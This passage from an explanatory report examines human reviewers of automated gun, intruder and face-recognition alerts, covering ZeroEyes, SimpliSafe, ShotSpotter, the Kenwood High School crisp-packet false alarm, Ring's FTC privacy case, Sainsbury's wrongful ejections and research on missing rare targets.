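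The reviewer's comparison depends on the quality of the saved photographs. SimpliSafe asks customers for clear pictures showing one face each, and warns that blurred or obstructed ones make matching difficult. It also tells them to enter real names instead of nicknames, presumably so a reviewer can check the name a visitor gives.

SimpliSafe limits the number of alerts mainly through rules about where and when its cameras may raise them. Customers should not point a camera at a busy pavement, a parking area in use or a neighbour's garden. They can enrol up to three cameras, which raise alerts only when the system is armed. The cheaper plan covers only 8 pm to 6 am, when fewer people have an innocent reason to be near the house. Under these rules, a larger share of the events the detector examines involve real trouble. Reviewers therefore see fewer false positives, and SimpliSafe doesn't need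 a stricter detection threshold, which would miss more intruders.

### ShotSpotter: a recording and its waveform

ShotSpotter uses microphones on lamp posts and utility poles to detect gunfire in more than 140 US cities. There are usually 15 to 20 microphones per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). The company that provides the service, also formerly called ShotSpotter, is now SoundThinking.

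When at least three microphones pick up a sudden, sharp sound, the software estimates where it came from by comparing arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up the sound one second later than another is about 340 metres farther from the source. Echoes off city buildings can cause errors in this calculation. An algorithm then classifies the sound as gunfire or something else.

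A reviewer in Washington, DC, or the San Francisco Bay Area listens to the recording and looks at its waveform, a graph of the sound over time. Under the New York Police Department's current policy (NYPD, 2026), the recording contains the suspicious sound and one second before and after it, and reviewers examine all the data about the incident before police receive an alert.

According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the review should take less than 60 seconds, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds. Max cites a company claim that police are notified less than 60 seconds after the noise. If so, the reviewer has only the part of that minute left after the software finishes.

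ShotSpotter installed its first sensors in 1996 and left emergency dispatchers and police to judge the sounds until 2011, when it added its own reviewers. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said at a 2013 court hearing that it sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen", according to the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*.

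Greene said that the company liked to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who tend to have a better ear. Recruits listened to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visited rifle ranges. Max found that the company's job advertisements were less specialised, asking for customer-service skills and at least a year of professional experience, "preferably in a call center". He also cites 2017 court testimony that training consisted of two to six weeks of on-the-job mentoring.

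SoundThinking now says that reviewers complete a two-month certification course and must detect gunfire with 99 percent accuracy. The course may have grown since 2017. The accuracy requirement means little unless we know which sounds are in the test, because a person could score 99 percent when telling gunshots from car horns and do much worse when telling them from firecrackers.

Max, head of forensic science at the Cook County Public Defender's Office in Illinois, compares ShotSpotter's reviewers unfavourably with fingerprint examiners, who train for one to two years. He is not a neutral critic, because his office has challenged ShotSpotter evidence in court. A few weeks' training may be enough to decide whether to send a patrol car, but the comparison is fairer when prosecutors use the same hurried decision as evidence at trial.

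### The ShotSpotter manual

The fullest account of how ShotSpotter's reviewers decide comes from a confidential 19-page manual written in 2021 by David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the review centres. The company argued for more than a year that the manual was a trade secret. It became available through the Chicago murder case against Michael Williams, and the Associated Press obtained a copy.

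Valdez told reviewers to consider several features of each sound:

- whether it has the rhythm of gunfire
- whether its waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree"
- whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind".

The tree shape presumably comes from a sound that starts abruptly and then fades. Its waveform is tall on the left and narrows to a point on the right, like a fir tree lying on its side. Firecrackers, nail guns and backfiring cars also make sounds that start abruptly and fade quickly. The pattern should help a reviewer rule out a rumbling lorry, but it will be less useful for telling a gunshot from a firecracker.

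If the features conflict, the reviewer may go by the sound. Valdez wrote that audio can be compelling enough to override everything else. Robert Maher, a gunshot-acoustics expert at Montana State University who read the manual for the Associated Press, said that some recordings are obvious but others are just a series of pings, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

The certainty test is hard to apply consistently because it depends on how sure each reviewer feels. When two reviewers feel completely sure that they are hearing gunfire, one may be right 99 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. The company could measure how reliable each reviewer's certainty is by testing them on recordings whose source it knows.

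In a section titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind", Valdez explained that the New York police had asked ShotSpotter not to send them alerts marked "probable gunfire". They wanted each sound classified as gunfire or not. Valdez thought this would train reviewers to be decisive and reduce the number of doubtful alerts.

Experts who spoke to the Associated Press worried that it would do the opposite. With so little time and no way to express doubt, reviewers might call a sound gunfire on weak evidence. But the demand for complete certainty encourages them to dismiss anything doubtful. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a reviewer is more afraid of missing a shooting or of sending police to a firecracker. ShotSpotter could check by comparing how often reviewers chose "gunfire" in New York before and after the change. The NYPD's 2026 policy is more cautious than the manual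 and describes an alert as a "possible gunfire report".

### How often reviewers overrule the machine

In 2021, ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the machine's classification more than 90 percent of the time, and that it employed them for the remaining cases. Reviewers can change a classification from gunfire to another sound, or the reverse. In the Williams case, the algorithm classified a sound as a firecracker with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer changed the classification to gunfire.

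The override rates of 10 percent for ShotSpotter and 95 percent for Queensland don't show that ShotSpotter's software is more accurate, because they cover different kinds of cases. Queensland's rate covers only the cases that its software flagged, whereas ShotSpotter's seems to cover both gunfire and other sounds, so it includes easy cases where the software and the reviewer agree that there was no gunfire.

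An override rate also doesn't show whether the reviewer or the software was right. Tom Chittum, a ShotSpotter vice president, told the Associated Press that the company's data on millions of incidents prove that human review makes the process more accurate. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, wanted the company to test whether the software and reviewer together outperform the software alone. He had worked on a study in which every human listener was worse than software at identifying voices. Recognising gunshots is a different task, but the result is a good reason not to assume that reviewers are better at it than software.

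When ShotSpotter gave the 10 percent figure for overrides, reviewers could still consider the algorithm's confidence score. The company stopped showing them the score in June 2022, saying it wanted to prioritise information more closely linked to accurate human assessments. If high scores had been making reviewers more likely to agree with the algorithm, the override rate should have risen afterwards. The company did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether the 10 percent figure still held.

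### Who should run the desk

The three desks give their reviewers very different evidence and options.

| | ZeroEyes | SimpliSafe Active Guard | ShotSpotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Still image | Live video | Short recording and waveform |
| Other evidence | More camera angles, if available | Saved faces and the visitor's answers | Other data about the incident |
| Advertised time | 3–5 seconds at best | Under 30 seconds | Under 60 seconds |
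| Decisions | Dispatch, reject or report a lesser problem to the customer | Ignore, question, deter, call the owner or request police | Gunfire or not gunfire, with "probable gunfire" as a third choice outside New York |
| Help from the machine | Box around the object | Person marked in red, written description | Classification, but no confidence score since June 2022 |

All three companies employ their own reviewers. The best argument for this is that a vendor can pool alerts from all its customers. ZeroEyes has cameras at thousands of locations and confirms about one gun a day. Even with only 2,000 locations, that would average one gun per location every five or six years. A school that reviewed its own alerts would have to keep someone available at all hours for an event they might never see. The vendor can also pass reviewers' corrections straight to its engineers.

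A customer's staff know the place and the people in it, so they may recognise the caretaker's drill, for example. Armenta reports in *ZeroEyes technology helps detect potential firearm threats* that alerts at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida go to the base's security teams, who decide whether they are false alarms. ZeroEyes says its own centre reviews every alert before sending any notification, so the base's teams may be providing a second check. Local knowledge is most useful at that stage because the vendor has already removed most of the false alarms.

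A third-party monitoring company can spread the cost of a night shift across several vendors' products. However, its staff would have to learn the typical mistakes of several detectors, and one more company would have access to the footage. Tom's Guide says SimpliSafe's in-house centre makes the company faster than competitors that use third parties, but gives no measurements. A third party has less reason than the vendor to hide the detector's mistakes, although this advantage is smaller if the vendor pays it.

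Vendors can also use reviewers' qualifications to compete for contracts. The governors of Missouri and Kansas vetoed several million dollars of funding for gun detection because they thought the legislation favoured ZeroEyes over its competitors, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Huberty said the legislation ZeroEyes supported would have required reviewers to hold federal and industry certifications, which its staff have. A buyer could seek good reviewers without favouring one vendor by requiring a minimum score on a test that any vendor's staff can take.

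### Designing the reviewer's screen

A still image is quick to send and judge, but it doesn't show what happened just before and after. A few seconds of video from Kenwood High School might have shown Taki Allen taking a crisp out of the packet. But watching five seconds of video would use up all of ZeroEyes' advertised time. A compromise is to show the still image first and loop a short clip beside it, so the reviewer can dispatch at once if the gun is obvious and watch the clip if it isn't.

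The number of possible verdicts matters most for doubtful alerts. Suppose a ShotSpotter reviewer hears ten sounds and correctly judges that each has a 60 percent chance of being gunfire. If the only choices are "gunfire" and "not gunfire", the reviewer must either send police to about four false alarms or dismiss about six real shootings. With a "probable gunfire" verdict, the reviewer can tell the police about the doubt, so they can send one car instead of four. If they would send the same number of officers either way, the third verdict makes no practical difference, and reviewers may use it to avoid difficult decisions. ZeroEyes' option of reporting a lesser problem to the customer has a clearer purpose because it leads to a different response.

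Showing reviewers the machine's confidence gives them more information, but it can make the machine's evidence count twice. If the machine and the reviewer make independent judgements, a desk can combine them as follows:

final odds = odds from the machine's score × strength of the reviewer's evidence

Suppose the score correctly implies an 80 percent chance of gunfire, or odds of 4 to 1. A reviewer who hasn't seen the score finds that the recording fits gunfire and firecrackers equally well, so the chance stays at 80 percent. Another reviewer sees the score, is swayed by it and reports that the recording fits gunfire four times better than firecrackers. Combining that report with the score counts the score twice, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94 percent chance, without any new evidence.

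Hiding the score avoids this problem, but the desk then needs a way to combine the two judgements. If it always follows the reviewer, it loses the information in the machine's score. Hiding the score may also not be enough. The New York City Comptroller describes the review as confirming or changing the machine's classification, which suggests that ShotSpotter's reviewers still know that classification. SimpliSafe's written descriptions could influence reviewers more than a number would, because a reviewer who has just read that a man is "trying the door" may see a burglar where others would see a neighbour knocking. ZeroEyes can hardly remove the box around the object, because reviewers would then waste seconds searching the picture.

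ZeroEyes, SimpliSafe and ShotSpotter all say that a single reviewer makes the decision. Adding a second reviewer creates much less work if that person checks only the alerts that the first one accepts. At ZeroEyes, the second reviewer would see only a handful of pictures a day, provided the first accepts few false alerts. The extra check would delay the response to every real emergency by a few seconds. Checking rejected alerts as well would catch some of the guns that the first reviewer dismissed, but it would roughly double the work.

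### Reviewers' access to private footage

More video usually helps reviewers decide, but it also lets them see more of people's private lives. SimpliSafe's reviewers can open an outdoor camera only while the system is armed, during a motion event and within the hours the customer has paid for. SimpliSafe says the reviewers must pass background checks and work in a secured location.

The rules for indoor cameras are stricter. A reviewer can watch live video only after an alarm signal reaches the monitoring centre, and loses access if the customer cancels the alarm, as SimpliSafe's *How is my Privacy Being Protected When Using Intruder Intervention?* explains. An amber light on the camera shows when somebody is watching, and a shutter covers the lens when the system is off or in "Home" mode, according to Digital Trends.

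These controls protect the customer better than they protect visitors, such as postal workers, who can't choose which cameras are enrolled. SimpliSafe says in its privacy terms that it may process the voices, images and facial features of people who enter a camera's view.

Still images and short recordings expose less, but more people appear in them when the alert threshold is loose. ZeroEyes says that its alert images show faces only when the detector has found a threatening object and there is a suspected danger to life. Since most flagged objects are harmless, its reviewers still see many people, including schoolchildren, who have done nothing wrong. Customers can specify how long the company keeps the images. ShotSpotter's clips include at most one second of sound before and after a bang, which leaves little room for conversation.

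Ring, a camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, is an example of what can happen without such limits. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Ring over its handling of customers' videos. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos, even if their jobs didn't require it. Until July 2017, they could also download and share the recordings freely.

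The complaint alleges that between June and August 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring had no technical means of detecting this. A colleague reported him, and her supervisor at first replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring dismissed him after the supervisor noticed that he was watching only "pretty girls".

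From September 2017, Ring's customer-service staff needed a customer's consent to see videos, and from February 2018, engineers needed a business reason. Ring didn't require consent for most employees and contractors until February 2019. In the meantime, according to the FTC, one employee spied on a female colleague through her camera, and another gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings. Because Ring didn't monitor access properly before February 2019, it couldn't tell how many other cases there had been.

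Ring's staff watched recordings to help customers, develop products and label people and objects for training algorithms, not to confirm alarms. A review desk that keeps its footage as training data creates the same opportunity for abuse, so its rules need to cover engineers as well as reviewers.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring's staff may review customers' private recordings only for specified reasons, such as complying with the law, investigating illegal activity, preventing harm or doing something the customer has expressly agreed to. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement. The exception for preventing harm seems to allow staff to check alarms.

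Each reviewer must receive training and attest that they will watch recordings only for the permitted purpose. Ring must limit access to what each job requires, check at least once a year that people still need it, and log every time someone opens a recording. With such logs, Ring might have caught the employee who watched 81 women's cameras even if no colleague had noticed. The privacy programme must run for 20 years, with outside assessments every two years.

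The order also gave Ring 30 days to delete recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed and labelled for research. Ring had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms developed from them, unless its chief executive swore that this was technically impossible. According to the FTC, Ring also had to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

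## Acting on the reviewer's decision: alarms, police calls and cancellations

A reviewer's decision has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. If the reviewer accepts an alert, staff have to tell responders what the camera showed, where and when, and how sure the reviewer is. If the reviewer rejects it, staff have to tell everyone who has already heard about it, which is easy when nobody outside the review desk has seen the alert but much harder when it has already reached a dozen phones.

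### Kenwood, minute by minute

At Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025, the school district's reviewers correctly rejected the alert about Taki Allen's crisp packet, but police came anyway. Blake Mitchell, an Omnilert spokesman, told The Banner that the image was "verified and forwarded" to the district within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

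| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a school-safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

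The district's reviewers had therefore reached the correct conclusion 17 minutes before police arrived. One of the three worked with the police department, and ten of the 15 people who received the notification were police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Officers still responded to the principal's report. Allen had put the empty packet in his pocket by then, so they could not see what the camera had recorded. They handcuffed and searched him, and found the packet.

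The report also sounded more certain as people passed it on. The software had found an object that resembled a gun, but Omnilert called the image "verified", which could easily lead a principal to think someone had confirmed a gun. The principal then sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, according to the complaint as summarised on the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. A screenshot still shows a possible gun after the desk has cancelled the alert. Officers would have learned from an accurate report that a camera had flagged a possible gun at 7:04, and that safety staff had found no threat and cancelled the alert by 7:06.

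### How the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened a text-message alert, followed its link to the video and paused the video to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which someone studying a video on a phone could overlook. The principal reported noticing it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

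The procedure was also confusing. A district spokeswoman first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer. She later said that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. The district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", but it could not show that they had learned this. It had no attendance logs for its Omnilert training, and the inspector general found that there had been only a few meetings and no individual instruction.

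Blaming the principal alone would be unfair. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". A shorter list of recipients, a more visible cancellation, an answered phone call or a check by the precinct might each have kept the police away.

### Withdrawing an alert

A cancellation sent by text arrives as a second message and leaves the original alert in place, so staff may notice the alert and miss the cancellation. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. An app could put the word "cancelled" across the picture and keep it there when the user zooms in or plays the video. Links in old messages could also open the marked picture. Moving from texts to an app might change little without those features.

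The desk also needs to know whether people have seen its cancellation. Matthews reports that the students' complaint alleges the principal never acknowledged the notice. A desk could telephone anyone who hasn't acknowledged a cancellation within, say, 30 seconds. At Kenwood, it would have had about 11 minutes to reach the principal.

These measures can't change a screenshot that someone has already forwarded. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Lawyers' Committee proposes logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. This is the most useful proposed change because it could keep officers from being sent to a cancelled alert however it reached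 the police, as long as the caller said it came from a camera. But the Kenwood officer called a local precinct, so the precinct would have needed to make the same check.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That makes sense when the person who wants to override it has only the picture the reviewers rejected. But a principal who sees a gun in the corridor has new evidence and should call the police immediately.

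### What changed after Kenwood

Eight days after the incident, the district promised to include reminders about Omnilert alerts in its annual safety training. Administrators with concerns would contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools, and police would remind school officers of the after-hours procedures. In a November 2025 report, the inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts.

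The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It told WMAR that the steps already under way were retraining and reminders. These may help a principal remember whom to call, but they don't make a cancellation easier to see.

The inspector general also examined claims of racial bias and found none, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Comparing its false alerts across groups would show whether it does. The finding also doesn't address whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white, a question Allen's grandfather raised.

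Later in 2025, police searched another school in the district, Parkville High, after Omnilert reported a possible gun at around 5 p.m. on a Friday. They found no threat, according to a Patch article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). The principal told families that a police supervisor had requested the search "out of an abundance of caution" and that students had moved to a supervised safe area. The supervisor's involvement and the students' relocation made this response more orderly than the one at Kenwood. Whether the search was justified depends on what the district's reviewers had concluded about the image, which remains unclear.

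The students' lawsuit against Omnilert, filed on 17 November 2026, also names the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using gun detection until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Politicians have mostly proposed more scrutiny. Parker and Pryce of The Baltimore Sun reported that city and county leaders wanted to review their AI security systems, including the city schools' $5.5 million deal with Evolv, another weapons-detection company. The Lawyers' Committee supports a proposed AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to assess risks such as harm to students from false alerts. The act would apply to companies like Omnilert, but not to how a school relays a cancellation.

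### Telling everyone at once or waiting

In Baltimore County, Omnilert's reviewers check alerts before they go out, but principals and police receive them while the school district's own safety staff are still reviewing them. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving police.

Jason Stoddard, head of safety and security for the Charles County school district, told The Banner that "principals are not security experts." In most cases he sends a principal the student's picture, asks who the student is and contacts the parents if, for example, the student was playing with a toy weapon. He says the district has had no false positives, so he presumably counts toy guns as correct detections. Baltimore County has many more students, so it would probably mishandle more alerts even if it followed the same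 procedure.

Waiting for the district's reviewers at Kenwood would have delayed the wider notification by about two minutes. Police arrived six minutes after the principal's call, so if the gun had been real, waiting might have meant they arrived after eight. In a shooting, that delay could lead to more deaths. But an early alert saves those two minutes only if somebody acts on it before the reviewers finish, and the district doesn't want principals to do that. Sending them alerts "for awareness" therefore risks a mistaken police call without much chance of a faster response.

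The risk that someone reports a cancelled alert to the police grows with the number of recipients. Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Suppose there were 3,000, and reviewers cancelled all but 30. If each recipient had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a cancelled alert to the police, 15 recipients would make four or five mistaken calls, and three would make about one. The one in 10,000 is invented, but at any low rate of error, cutting the number of recipients by four-fifths cuts the mistaken calls by about four-fifths.

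An unconfirmed alert should go only to people who can respond usefully without causing much harm if it is wrong, such as a guard who can check another camera or lock an outside door. Locking down the whole school frightens pupils and should usually wait for a reviewer, especially if the review takes only a few seconds. If it takes two minutes, speeding up the review is safer than telling more people. Because a reviewer's absence could stop a real alarm, the desk also needs a time limit, after which an unanswered alert goes to a backup reviewer or to the police, clearly marked as unconfirmed.

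### Telling police how serious an alarm is

The US alarm industry has a standard way to describe burglar alarms to police. It is called TMA-AVS-01 and comes from The Monitoring Association, a trade body for companies that monitor alarms. The monitoring company gives each alarm a level based on what it knows:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No call to police is needed. |
| 1 | The company is requesting police with little or no information beyond the alarm signal. |
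| 2 | Someone is, or very probably is, at the site, but their intent is unknown. |
| 3 | Someone is at the site and appears to threaten property. |
| 4 | Someone is at the site and appears to threaten life. |

Suppose a motion sensor trips in a closed shop and the owner doesn't answer the phone. The operator can report only Level 1. Video of a stranger in the stockroom would raise the alarm to Level 2, and video of the stranger breaking open the till would raise it to Level 3. If the stranger attacked a cleaner, the alarm would be Level 4. If the owner called before the operator had contacted the police, and explained that she had set off the sensor herself, it would be Level 0.

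The standard doesn't dictate how police respond. One department might give a Level 1 alarm its lowest priority and treat a Level 3 alarm as a crime in progress. In a city that requires verified response, police normally wouldn't go to a Level 1 burglar alarm, but they might go if video showed an intruder. Video can also lower an alarm's priority by showing that the person in the stockroom is an employee.

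The levels describe what the operator thinks is happening, not how likely the operator is to be right. A reviewer who mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and thought the person holding it was about to shoot, would report Level 4, and the mistake would get the fastest response. A gun-detection desk that used the levels would still need to tell police how clear the picture was and, if possible, send it to them.

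### Responding without the police

Many real events don't need police. A desk can take milder steps, such as speaking through the camera as SimpliSafe's reviewers do or telephoning a parent, on weaker evidence because they do less harm when the reviewer is wrong. With p as the chance that the event is real, B as the harm prevented and H as the harm of a false alarm, the earlier rule for sending a picture to a reviewer reduces to:

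p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a theft would cost $1,000, and either speaking to the thief or calling the police would prevent it. If asking an innocent visitor "Can I help you?" does $5 of harm, the reviewer should speak once the chance of a theft exceeds about 0.5 percent. If a needless police visit does $5,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the reviewer should call the police only once the chance exceeds 83 percent.

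The harm depends on what the reviewer says. A visitor can easily answer a question, but may find an accusation frightening or humiliating. Speaking is also a poor choice in some emergencies, because a gunman could learn that someone has noticed him before people nearby have had time to hide.

### The wrong shopper at Sainsbury's

Shop staff can harm an innocent person without calling the police. On 6 August 2026, two managers approached Matt Arnold, a 46-year-old comedy promoter, at a self-checkout in the Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, London. The store used facial recognition from the company Facewatch to look for suspected offenders. According to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*, staff told Arnold they couldn't serve him because of an alleged incident earlier that week. They asked him to leave and told him to contact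 Facewatch. He learned the next day that the store had removed him by mistake.

The software may have matched Arnold with somebody else's face, or it may have identified the right person and staff then confronted Arnold by mistake. Sainsbury's says its staff mishandled a valid alert and that a trained manager must review every potential match, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). Facewatch says its technology was "not at fault", according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*.

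If the alert was valid, the software probably recognised another shopper and staff confused Arnold with that person. The available evidence therefore suggests that staff made the mistake. It doesn't show whether they made it when a manager reviewed the match or when the managers went to find the shopper, and the same people may have done both. Both companies have a commercial interest in clearing the software, so the images and the alert log would be better evidence than their statements.

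A similar case had already occurred at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, also in London. Donaldson (2026), in *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software*, reported that staff ejected Warren Rajah, a data professional, because they mistakenly believed the system had flagged him. In the headline, the blame fell on the software, but Sainsbury's again called it "human error". Two such cases in one year suggest that the company needed a better way to match alerts to the right shoppers, as well as more careful managers.

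Sainsbury's says its facial recognition system is 99.98 percent accurate, but an employee could still approach the wrong person even when the face match is correct. An alert should include the time, the camera's location and a picture from that visit showing the shopper's clothes. The employee should compare the picture with the person in front of them before speaking. If the shopper objects, a second employee should check the match immediately. One customer, Arnold, had to leave his shopping and wait until the next day for a correction.

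Wilmot (2026) reported on 17 August, in *3 smart home security lessons we can learn from Sainsbury's AI camera*, that Sainsbury's had suspended facial recognition at its East Dulwich store. The suspension prevents staff there from mishandling another Facewatch alert, but they could make the same mistake with a suspect's photograph or a colleague's description.

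## How reviewers go wrong and what reduces their errors

The calculations so far are based on a reviewer who accepts 95 percent of real guns and passes one in 1,000 false alerts. In practice, both rates vary with how often real guns appear, how fast the alerts arrive, what the reviewer has already learned from the machine and what the customer wants.

### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A reviewer who missed 30 percent of flagged guns instead of 5 percent would cut the total sensitivity in the earlier example from 85.5 to 63 percent.

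People watching security cameras also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes an experiment in which 108 people watched four camera views at once for two hours. They counted hats and clicked to summon police if they saw a threat. People with two threats to find missed about 45 percent of them, while those with 25 threats missed 25 percent. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Counting hats made the task harder than reviewing alerts, where software has already selected the image.

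Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Expert mammogram readers missed 30 percent of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where it was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

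Most of those comparisons used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 percent of images. Reviewers see real guns much less often than that. The closest evidence comes from a phone game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

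People who miss rare objects can usually still tell them apart from harmless ones, but they want more evidence before they say yes. Psychologists measure the two things separately:

d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of empty images wrongly reported)

c = −½ × [z(share of targets found) + z(share of empty images wrongly reported)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 98 percent becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from other objects, and a higher c means they demand more evidence before reporting a target.

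In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found about 58 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 40 percent when a tenth did. Their false reports fell from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Calculated from these averages, their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) was nearly the same, at about 2.3 for common targets and 2.4 for rare ones, but their reluctance to report a target (c) rose from about 0.9 to 1.45. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across their 62 comparisons, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than their estimate.

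Demanding more evidence makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because a doubtful object is usually harmless. But it is a poor policy for reviewing gun-detection alerts, where a miss can be far worse than a false alarm.

The box that ZeroEyes draws around a suspicious object should prevent some misses, because the reviewer can't give up before looking in the right place, but it may not make the reviewer more willing to confirm the alert. Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target and then decide whether it was the target, which is roughly how a detector and a reviewer divide the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the rare-target effect returned in the second step.

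Some misses are probably lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter, and asked them after a quarter of the displays whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about c, because someone who answers "nothing there" while their mind is wandering will report fewer real targets and fewer false ones. In the formulas, that pattern looks the same as requiring more evidence.

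### Planted test images

Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats by showing screeners fake ones. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message, either confirming that the threat they caught was a test or telling them they missed it. Many countries require airports to use the system, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to retrain.

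Becker and colleagues tested whether planted images also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback. It made little difference whether the tests came in one block or were scattered through the session. With the tests, students also took longer to decide that a display had no T, about 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

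The students' false reports didn't increase noticeably, but they made up about 1 percent of responses to empty displays, so an increase of one in 1,000 would have been hard to see. At the imaginary school system's desk, the same increase would double the number of false alarms sent to police.

Test images mainly help people find things that resemble those images. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Planting only pictures of pistols held at arm's length might therefore do little to help reviewers recognise rifles or half-hidden guns. The pictures also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible editing flaws and implausible scenes could make airport tests less effective.

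The tests would take little time for a person who reviews gun alerts. If the reviewer sees 2,000 still images in a shift, adding about 41 planted gun images would bring guns to 2 percent of the total. Checking them at five seconds each would take less than four minutes. Reaching 10 percent would require about 222 planted images and 19 minutes.

When a reviewer presses "dispatch" on a picture with a gun added as a test, the software must stop the alert from reaching the police. It must also show the original picture again afterwards, and a test must never delay a real alert. In one airport study, staff rescreened every bag whose image had included a planted threat, because the bag itself could have contained a real one.

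A good score on planted images doesn't guarantee good results with real threats. Screeners at one large European airport missed about 13 percent of planted items at the checkpoint, but in an undercover operation elsewhere, screeners missed more than 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives. The undercover items may have been better hidden or less familiar.

Several simpler remedies have failed to remove the rare-target effect. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, split each display in half, or made people wait before answering. Recording people on video improved their detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

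### Feedback on outcomes

Telling reviewers immediately whether each decision was right can worsen their performance when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people became significantly more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback after every image. Almost all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none.

Without feedback, people can drift towards "yes" instead. Levari and colleagues found that when one category of objects became rarer, people judging objects one at a time began to count more doubtful cases as belonging to it. Someone reviewing gun alerts might similarly start to confirm alerts for umbrellas that they would have dismissed a month earlier. In studies of more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback has mostly reduced the bias towards "no" without reliably creating one towards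 "yes".

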